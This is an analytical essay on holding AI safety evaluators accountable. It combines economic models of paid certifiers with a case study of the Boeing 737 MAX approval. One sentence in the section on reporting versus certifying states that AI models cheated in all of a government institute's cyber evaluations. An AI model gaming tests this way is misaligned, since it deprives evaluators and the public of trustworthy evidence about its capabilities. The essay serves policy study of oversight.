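# Holding evaluators to account when they approve frontier AI systems as safe to deploy

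## What AI evaluators sign off on, and how a certifier can be held to account

A certifier is a public or private body whose approval other people rely on as evidence that a product or statement is sound. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, accounting firms certify company accounts, and credit-rating agencies rate bonds. Similar work has developed in artificial intelligence since 2023. Outside organisations now test many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often before they are released to the public. If one of those models later does serious harm, the consequences for its testers will depend on what they claimed to have shown and who has the power to hold them to account.

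A developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides whether to release it. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the model or its safeguards. Some evaluators are private, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are government bodies. One of the largest government bodies is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. An auditor, in accounting or in AI, instead checks records, controls or compliance against a stated standard.

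### From finished training to release

After a model finishes training, the developer's own staff test it first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes their work as two stages. In the first stage, they measure dangerous capabilities and compare the results with thresholds in the company's own safety policy. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. If the model crosses one, the developer moves to the second stage, in which it adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent releases crossed thresholds for chemical,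 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections.

Developers usually invite evaluators in and decide when and how deeply they test. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for evaluators. They may check the developer's work by rerunning its tests or looking for holes in its safety argument. They may attack the model with their own methods. They may also supply expertise the developer lacks, though the Forum acknowledges that this work is less about judging safety claims than about building specialised tests or adding staff at busy times. So when a company says outsiders tested its model, it may mean anything from an independent attack to contract labour.

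The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, describes its tests. Some are long sets of questions that software grades. In others, an AI agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe the model by hand, and some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute was then piloting three tiers of testing. The automated tier took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of partly manual testing, and worrying results at that stage led to several weeks of expert work. If the quick tests miss a capability, nothing triggers the slower ones. The institute listed this problem as an open scientific question.

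Evaluators need sufficient access as much as they need time. A model that refuses a dangerous request may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but be held back by a safeguard that somebody will eventually break. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs a version without the safeguards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's internal activations and written reasoning. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts.

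The findings then go back to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," one AISI researcher said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to the same article, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Both are on the market. A bad finding therefore gives the developer problems to fix and perhaps a reason to delay release, but it does not block release.

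CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts that Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in spring 2026, and that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published its findings within a week. AISI reported continued improvement on hidden-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It was up to Anthropic to decide how to respond, because the developer has the final say on release unless a government intervenes using some other power.

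AISI's access to models is insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

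### Reporting, auditing and certifying

Public debate tends to conflate reporting test results, auditing compliance and certifying safety. An evaluator that reports test results makes a narrow claim about what the model did under particular conditions and with a given amount of effort. Such a report can be accurate and still give a buyer little information about safety. An auditor that checks compliance claims that a company's conduct matched a standard. That standard may be no more than the company's own policy, so a clean audit may mean only that the developer faithfully followed a weak policy. A certifier makes the larger claim that the model is safe to release.

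A reader who sees "third-party assessment" or "assurance" in a press release cannot tell which of the three acts took place, because both terms are broad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outside parties who "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify". British officials prefer "assurance", which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses to cover measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

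From the start, AISI presented itself as reporting on systems rather than certifying them. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out designating any system as "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. In its statement of approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) added that it gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and that it was a "secondary check" and not a regulator. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, gave the reason in October 2024, writing that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

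A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by eliciting it, but a failure to elicit it shows only that these testers did not manage it with the tools and time they had. A determined attacker may have more people, tools and time. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power available to an AI agent changes how capable the agent appears, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers also disagree on method. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British institute and its American counterpart use different assessments, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The international network of government institutes completed its first shared guidance on good practice only in July 2026, as the AI Security Institute (2026) reported from Seoul.

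The AI Security Institute has moved towards standards, but hardly towards certification. In October 2026 its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with companies on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and added that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements. Formal standards would give auditors something to check against, but would not make anyone able to vouch for a model. The institute also wrote, in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Given that view, the institute is in no position to issue safety certificates for the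 next generation of models.

British politicians disagree about independent testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, counted ten gaps in the country's framework, including no independent verification of safety claims, no power to halt deployment, and inadequate liability. Weeks later, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain might lose access to foreign models if it acted alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest getting round the scientific problem by having the national accreditation service certify the firms that do the testing rather than the models. This would promise only that a firm is competent, though buyers may not understand it that way.

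Even with these disclaimers, whether an evaluator is a certifier depends partly on how others use its findings. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". If a developer releases a model partly because an evaluator found little to worry about, and customers buy it partly for the same reason, the evaluator's report is serving in part as an approval.

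### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier makes a false approval when it approves something it should have refused, and a false refusal when it refuses something that was fit to approve. No certifier with imperfect tests can eliminate both. If it demands more evidence, it will let fewer dangerous products through but hold up more harmless ones.

A little arithmetic shows how the consequences for the certifier shape its choice. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a model is dangerous. Let *A* be what the certifier itself would lose by a false approval and *B* what it would lose by a false refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. A certifier that minds only its own losses will approve when the first is smaller, which works out as

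*p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If a false approval would harm a certifier nine times as much as a false refusal, it approves a system only when the chance of danger is below 10 per cent. If a false approval would do it no harm but a refusal would lose it a client, the cut-off rises to 100 per cent, and it approves any system that isn't certain to be dangerous. The public loses from both errors too, through the harm done by dangerous models that are approved and the benefits lost when good ones are refused. Accountability works when it brings the ratio between the certifier's two losses close to the public's ratio. Heavier penalties for false approval help only up to that point.

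False approvals are usually more visible than false refusals. They leave identifiable victims, a date, and a document the certifier signed. When a false refusal delays a treatment by two years, for example, the patients who would have benefited rarely know it. A product kept off the market also produces no record of use that could show the certifier was wrong.

The pattern may be weaker in AI. A developer whose model is stuck in review is rich and articulate, and will say loudly that the reviewers are mistaken. The harm from a wrongly approved model can be hard to trace, for instance when a criminal uses it for one step of a fraud that also relied on other tools. The victims of a large accident should still be more visible than a delayed developer, but the victims of small, scattered harms may not be.

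### Who can call a certifier to account

There are six main routes, and they differ most in who can start them.

| Route | Who can start it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The client, or an outsider who suffered a loss | A court that accepts a duty towards that person, and usually proof of carelessness |
| Fines or prosecution | Regulators and public prosecutors | A law that covers what the certifier did |
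| Loss of licence | The authority that granted it | The certifier needing a licence to work |
| Inspection of its work | An oversight body with a right to see the files | Inspectors who know enough to redo the judgement |
| Loss of reputation | Clients, users, journalists, other researchers | Enough published detail to judge the work by |
| Political scrutiny | Legislatures, ministers, public inquiries | Political attention, which tends to follow a disaster |

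Most of these mechanisms apply only after something goes wrong in public, so they mainly address false approvals. Inspection is the exception, because an inspector can review the file on an approval that has harmed nobody and find that the certifier skipped half the work, or review the file on a refusal and find that the reasons were poor.

Several of these ways of holding a certifier to account work less well for AI evaluators. A developer that wanted the approval has little reason to sue over it until the model causes trouble, and the people the model injures have no contract with the evaluator. The threat of losing a licence requires a licensing system, and the nearest thing so far is in California, where the law gives the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) to AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Reputation depends on disclosure, but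 the AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and that it would publish only a selection of results. Preventing gaming is a good reason to keep methods confidential, but outsiders then have less information for judging the evaluator's work.

If a damages claim reaches court, much depends on the liability rule. Under ordinary negligence, a certifier pays if its work fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law expects. Under strict liability, the certifier pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. A safe harbour protects a certifier from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following an approved testing protocol.

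Even where no law provides a safe harbour, certifiers often claim a similar protection by arguing that they are not to blame for a wrong approval because they followed the prescribed steps. This is the procedural-compliance defence. Suppose an evaluator's contract lists forty hacking tests. It runs all forty, the model fails to complete the dangerous ones, and the developer releases it. A criminal then gives the same model ten times the computing power and breaks into a hospital network. The evaluator replies that it ran every test on the list. This defence has some merit, since the alternative is to penalise testers for the immaturity of their science. But if completing the list protects an evaluator from blame, it has no reason to run a forty-first test, even when it suspects that the forty are not enough.

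Rules also do little good if the certifier has gradually come to serve the companies it checks. This is called regulatory capture, and it can happen through money, careers, dependence on the companies' knowledge or political pressure. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Interior Department reported that a federal inspector of offshore oil platforms had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. Capture can also be subtler. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill to see new models has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if no one ever mentions it.

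Some arrangements make the certifier dependent on the party it checks. Under delegated certification, a public authority lets private parties, sometimes the manufacturer's own staff, make findings on its behalf, usually because they know the product better than the authority does. Under a client-pays arrangement, the party being checked chooses and pays its certifier, and a certifier that refuses too often may lose clients to competitors.

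## Economic models of a paid certifier

A certifier whose client chooses and pays it weighs a fairly sure gain from approving against an uncertain loss if the approval turns out to be wrong. Economists have studied that choice for decades, mostly with accountants and credit-rating agencies in mind. Much of their work concerns one or another term of a single inequality. A certifier that cares only about money gains by approving an unsafe product when

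*B* > *p* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*) + *R*.

The letters have new meanings here. *B* is the fee plus the future business that approval brings. *p* is the chance that the failure comes to light, and *q* is the chance that a court then holds the certifier liable. *L* is the damages, and *A* is the certifier's total assets. The formula uses the smaller of *L* and *A* because a court cannot collect more than the certifier has. *R* is the expected loss of reputation, in money.

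In a hypothetical case, approval is worth $12 million to an evaluator. The failure has a 1 per cent chance of coming to light, a court would then find against the evaluator half the time, and the damages would be $10 billion. *R* is zero for now. If the evaluator could pay in full, a false approval would cost it $50 million on average (1% × 50% × $10 billion), so it would refuse. If it owns only $20 million, the expected cost falls to $100,000, and it approves. Raising the damages to $100 billion would change nothing, because it would still have only $20 million to lose. For liability alone to deter it, the evaluator would need about $2.4 billion at stake ($12 million divided by 0.5 per cent).

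The other terms can also help. A reputational loss of just under $12 million would be enough. So would a penalty that took the whole $20 million, if the combined chance of discovery and punishment were above 60 per cent. Lawsuits brought only after an accident will rarely make punishment that likely, but inspections backed by penalties might.

The inequality simplifies in two ways that matter for AI. First, it assumes the certifier knows that the product is unsafe, whereas an evaluator usually chooses how hard to look and saves money by looking less. Second, *B* need not be cash, and for a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot compel a company to share a model, it may include access to the company's next model.

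### Why hold the certifier liable at all

The developer makes the model and earns most of the profit, so it is the obvious party to sue. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should also impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but might be able to prevent it. Kraakman's examples ranged from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire illegal immigrants.

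Liability of this kind is useful only if the gatekeeper can detect the problem at a tolerable cost and can stop or delay the client by refusing approval. An accountant can hold up a share sale by withholding a signature the company needs. An AI evaluator that objects to a model usually can't stop its release, because the developer can release it anyway or ask someone else to test it. Making the evaluator liable might change what it writes in its reports more than it changes which models reach the public. Liability could also lead evaluators to refuse to test the most dangerous models, which most need outside testing.

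### Certifiers that cannot pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a party that can make an accident less likely by taking care, but owns less than the accident would cost. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and once its assets pass a certain threshold, its care rises with its wealth.

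Negligence gives the evaluator a stronger incentive to take care in this model. A party that meets the standard of care escapes liability, while under strict liability care only lowers the chance of a judgment against it. Suppose our $20 million evaluator could spend $1 million on extra tests that cut the chance of a ruinous judgment from 10 to 8 per cent. Under strict liability the tests save it 2 per cent of $20 million, or $400,000, so it skips them. If the same tests would satisfy a negligence standard, they remove the whole 10 per cent risk and save it $2 million, so it runs them.

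That ranking depends on Shavell's assumption, made partly to keep the mathematics simple, that care takes effort but costs no money. The assumption fits evaluators badly because testing a frontier model requires spending on salaries and computing time, and a court can't take money that has already been spent. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, the ranking reverses when care costs money, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence. The theory therefore doesn't settle which rule suits a small evaluator, but it does imply that neither works well if the evaluator has almost nothing to lose.

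Shavell also found that parties with too few assets take up risky activities too readily. This could distort which certifiers get the work. In the invented example, the firm with $20 million would sign a false approval for anything above $100,000, while a firm able to pay $10 billion would want more than $50 million. A developer choosing on price would hire the first firm, which has less to lose.

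Insurance would cover losses that a judgment-proof firm cannot pay, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If our evaluator bought $10 billion of cover, 99.8 per cent of the premium would go towards losses it would otherwise never bear. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem, but the effect on care depends on what insurers can observe. In Shavell's model, the insured party takes the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe care and price it, but a fully insured party takes none if they cannot, because even its own assets are now safe. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It may skimp on training its operators if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained.

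In terms of the inequality, an insurer that could recognise an unsound approval would add about $50 million to the premium for it, and the evaluator would refuse to approve the system. An insurer that charged the same for every approval would leave the evaluator with $12 million and remove the $100,000 of expected cost the evaluator had faced. An insurer can check fairly easily whether an evaluator employs enough staff or keeps proper records. Judging whether the staff pursued an odd result would be much harder, and in a young field the insurer has few past claims to learn from.

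Another remedy is to let only wealthy firms certify. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules may shut out parties whose participation would be desirable. A party may be able to cover the *expected* harm from its work but not the worst case. A $2.4 billion threshold would exclude almost every independent testing group and leave the work to large companies that may sell other services to the same developers.

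### Uncertain standards and too much caution

So far the danger has been too little care. A certifier that can pay may instead take too much, particularly if it does not know what a court will expect. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, let *x* stand for how risky a party's conduct is, *L*(*x*) for the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) for the chance that a court finds the conduct below standard. The party expects to pay *F*(*x*) × *L*(*x*). Starting from the level of risk that is best for society, its temptation to take more or less depends on the sign of

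(1 − *F*) × *L*′ − *F*′ × *L*,

where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term is the pull towards carelessness, which comes from the chance of getting away with it. The second is the pull towards excessive caution, which comes from the chance that a little more care will spare the party the entire bill. If the second is larger, the party overshoots.

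Suppose an evaluator's current testing leaves expected harm of $10 million and a 50 per cent chance of liability. Another week of tests would reduce the expected harm to $9.8 million and the chance of liability to 45 per cent. The evaluator's expected liability would fall from $5 million to $4.41 million, so it would pay up to $590,000 for a week of tests worth only $200,000 to society. Now suppose courts decide such cases so erratically that the chance of liability stays at 50 per cent whatever the evaluator does. The extra week would then save the evaluator only $100,000, so it would refuse to spend $150,000 on tests worth $200,000 to society. Uncertainty about liability can therefore lead to too much testing or too little, depending mostly on whether better work visibly improves a defendant's chances.

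Calfee and Craswell used this to argue against the traditional advice to multiply damages by one over the chance of punishment, which would mean multiplying by 200 in the opening example. They showed that the advice is right if a careless party pays only for the harm beyond what a careful one would have caused. If it pays for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than this and can be less than one. Courts' errors also don't cancel out when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

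These results assume parties that are indifferent to risk, have identical costs and benefits, and can pay in full. A firm with only $20 million can lose no more than that, which weakens its incentive to be careful. But a small firm's managers may still care a great deal about losing the business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) adds that uncertainty hurts firms when enforcers are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. An evaluator in that position might test for longer than is useful, hedge its findings so heavily that they are useless, or leave the business.

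Clear standards would remove the uncertainty. In Calfee and Craswell's model, when everyone knows the standard and it is set at the socially best level, parties do exactly what it requires. But by the same logic, evaluators given a checklist that was too short would do only what was on it. A vaguer duty to use reasonable skill would give them a reason to go beyond the checklist, but also some reason to do too much.

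### Reputation, and shopping for approval

Certifiers often reply that they would never risk their reputation for one client, which amounts to saying that *R* is large. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that argument in a formal model of a rating agency. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once rating complex products becomes a major source of income, the agency is too lax with some probability, and when it has built a good enough reputation through accurate ratings, it inflates ratings with certainty.

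This is worrying for an evaluator that only tests frontier models, since all its work is complex and it has no simpler business to protect. An evaluator funded by grants or taxes has less to gain from a fee, though it may still fear losing access to models. The economic model also includes only one agency, so it leaves out the effects of competition.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add a second agency. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency sets its fee, studies the investment to get an imperfect signal of its quality, and proposes a rating. The issuer, the company selling the investment, pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors see through the conflict of interest and others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied and, if it did, ignore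 its ratings from then on.

A rating agency whose signal indicates a bad investment will still publish a good rating if its fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Suppose the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, a bad investment defaults 20 per cent of the time, and the agency's reputation is worth $100 million. A false rating then costs the agency an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $18 million, so it will publish one for any larger fee. In a boom, more investors take ratings at face value, so issuers will pay more for a good one, and fewer investments default, so false ratings are harder to detect. The model therefore predicts that ratings are least reliable in good times. Economists have since compared this prediction with the record of the 2000s.

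Bolton and colleagues found that adding a second rating agency can make matters worse, even if both agencies are honest, because the issuer can hide the rating it dislikes. Suppose each honest certifier has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a bad product for a good one. A client with a bad product then has a 10 per cent chance of a favourable report if it asks one certifier, a 19 per cent chance of at least one if it asks two, and a 41 per cent chance if it asks five. Skreta and Veldkamp, in a 2009 model that Bolton and colleagues summarise, also assumed truthful agencies and found that noisier information gives issuers more room to shop for a favourable rating. This is a concern for AI, where testers using different methods can easily reach different answers about the same model.

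The case against competition holds only if there are enough trusting investors to make it worthwhile for issuers to shop for ratings, and two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates. If issuers had to buy and publish both ratings, the second opinion would be useful again. Bolton and colleagues favoured making issuers pay before they see a proposed rating and making agencies disclose every rating they produce. But an agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard. If nobody can check its effort, it will choose a method no better than tossing a coin, so Bolton and colleagues also wanted someone to oversee the methods.

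Their least realistic assumption, which they call somewhat extreme, is that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. After an AI accident, outsiders may struggle to tell an evaluator that concealed a danger from one that honestly missed it. If outsiders forgive both, *R* is too small to deter dishonesty, but if they punish both, an honest evaluator can lose its reputation through bad luck.

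Some economists trust reputation more. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley built a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, although those who buy ratings can still hide the ones they dislike. They focus on regulators' reliance on ratings rather than on who pays for them. The disagreement is largely about whether users can stop using a certifier they no longer trust. If a law required an evaluator's report before release, developers would keep buying reports whether or not anyone believed them, so a poor reputation would harm the evaluator much less.

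### A simulated market for AI evaluation

All these models leave out most of the people who react to an AI test score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to include them in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which simulates 40 months of activity among six developers, one evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Fixed rules make all the decisions in some runs, while in others large language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the product can really do.

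The main experiment compared five arrangements, from entirely public tests to entirely secret ones, including a control in which secret tests rewarded the same abilities in the same proportions as public ones. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers for whom that test was most relevant. In the runs with language models, moving from all-public to all-secret tests narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The secret clinical test gave more weight to general reasoning, at which developers were already strong, and less to knowledge. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to clinicians. Secrecy may prevent gaming, but in this simulation a secret test could still be misleading if it measured a slightly different mix of skills. However,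 the researchers set those mixes by hand and offer the results as hypotheses about real markets rather than predictions.

In a smaller experiment that bears directly on *B*, the evaluator became a business that charged for each submission, let developers enter several versions and publish the best score, and gave paying customers early information about new tests. This is a form of shopping in which the developer keeps the same evaluator and varies the product. Dave and colleagues recount a real example, in which Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. In both of the experiment's runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01. One developer gained an average of eight percentage points of market share while slightly reducing the share of its budget that went to safety. Two runs can suggest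 the direction of an effect but are too few to estimate its size well. Market concentration fell in these two runs but rose, though not reliably, across 30 runs with fixed rules.

The simulated evaluator has no rivals and no reputation to lose. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in the month after a serious incident and later faced an audit. The evaluator that had scored its model carried on as before.

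## Aviation: the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, relying partly on findings by Boeing's own employees. By 10 March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software whose dangers some of those employees had already noticed. Congress, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General and foreign regulators have since examined the records and documented in unusual detail what Boeing and the FAA each knew.

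### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A new airliner's design needs a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. After the crashes, the transportation secretary set up the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) puts the usual time for type certification at five to eight years, and the MAX took five.

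The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that certificate rather than apply for a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA checks the new parts and whatever they affect, while unaffected parts can meet older regulations. Boeing also obtained an exception from a rule on crew alerts. Most modern airliners have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the FAA accepted that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive.

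The manufacturer does much of the checking. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company runs a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, whom it calls authorised representatives. The Inspector General found that some had worked on the designs they then approved (report described in Dowling, 2021, *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*).

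Boeing and the FAA divided the MAX project into 93 certification plans. According to the Special Committee, the FAA at first left 35 of them to Boeing's unit and kept 58 for itself, then handed over more as its confidence in the design and in Boeing grew. The work it handed over included the safety assessment of the flight controls.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

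The fullest history of what followed is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's emails and meeting minutes.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing answered that no rule required it to share those documents.

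In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe the MCAS software as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed.

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In the economic models, avoiding that cost is part of *B*, the gain from a favourable finding. Boeing also employed the people who made many of the findings.

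In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them, and Boeing kept that design after the question.

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. The software had to move the stabiliser further, by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, and it could do so repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project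 engineer who approved the change, later told the House committee that he had not known about the 10-second test, that MCAS relied on one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

A few hours after Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its approval of the redesign with Forkner's request.

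In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots dismissed these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. The company's experts had therefore identified the main factors in both crashes more than two years before the first one.

Boeing never submitted certification documents to the FAA showing how much more powerful MCAS had become, according to an Inspector General's report covered in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements did not. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the multinational reviewers also found too few FAA specialists on the project, and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS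 to judge whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

Pressure may explain why the representatives did not speak up. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covers only the perceptions of those who replied, so it cannot establish that pressure silenced anyone over MCAS, but it does show that Boeing had reason to doubt its unit's independence four months before the aircraft's approval. The FAA had a similar problem among its own staff. In a draft survey from 2020, 43 per cent of respondents in its safety organisation thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 34 per cent cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety issues.

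### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a newly installed refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the remedy in the log. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. They fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

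The approved design included a warning to pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017, and an authorised representative had accepted its plan to wait until 2020 to fix it.

The FAA then had a second chance to withdraw its approval. Nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots whose stabiliser moved by itself, without naming MCAS. It estimated in a risk analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a later review, summarised by HSToday, the Inspector General found that these steps followed the FAA's process for assessing risk after an accident.

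On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

### Who answered for it

Boeing and the FAA both used the procedural-compliance defence, suggesting that they had followed the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that both had followed the established certification process, and Republican leaders on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee made the same point (AJOT). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the approval of a fatally flawed aircraft under that process a "fundamental indictment" of the process (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2021).

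These positions are compatible. The House committee acknowledged that people in Boeing's unit broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent, and the multinational reviewers warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. But the defence omits Boeing's admission, in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A certifier that follows its procedure correctly can still reach the wrong answer if it is given false information.

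Under that agreement, Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and avoided trial on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest on the airline's firm orders if the FAA had required simulator training. The 20-month grounding in the United States cost Boeing far more than the fine.

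Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then offered to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, including money for the victims' families and for its own safety programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. The families contested the decision in the appeals court.

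The FAA's own penalties were much smaller. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on members of its ODA unit, according to HSToday. This is about 0.6 per cent of the lower estimate of what simulator training would have cost the company, so a penalty of this size would have given managers little reason to avoid pressuring the unit's members.

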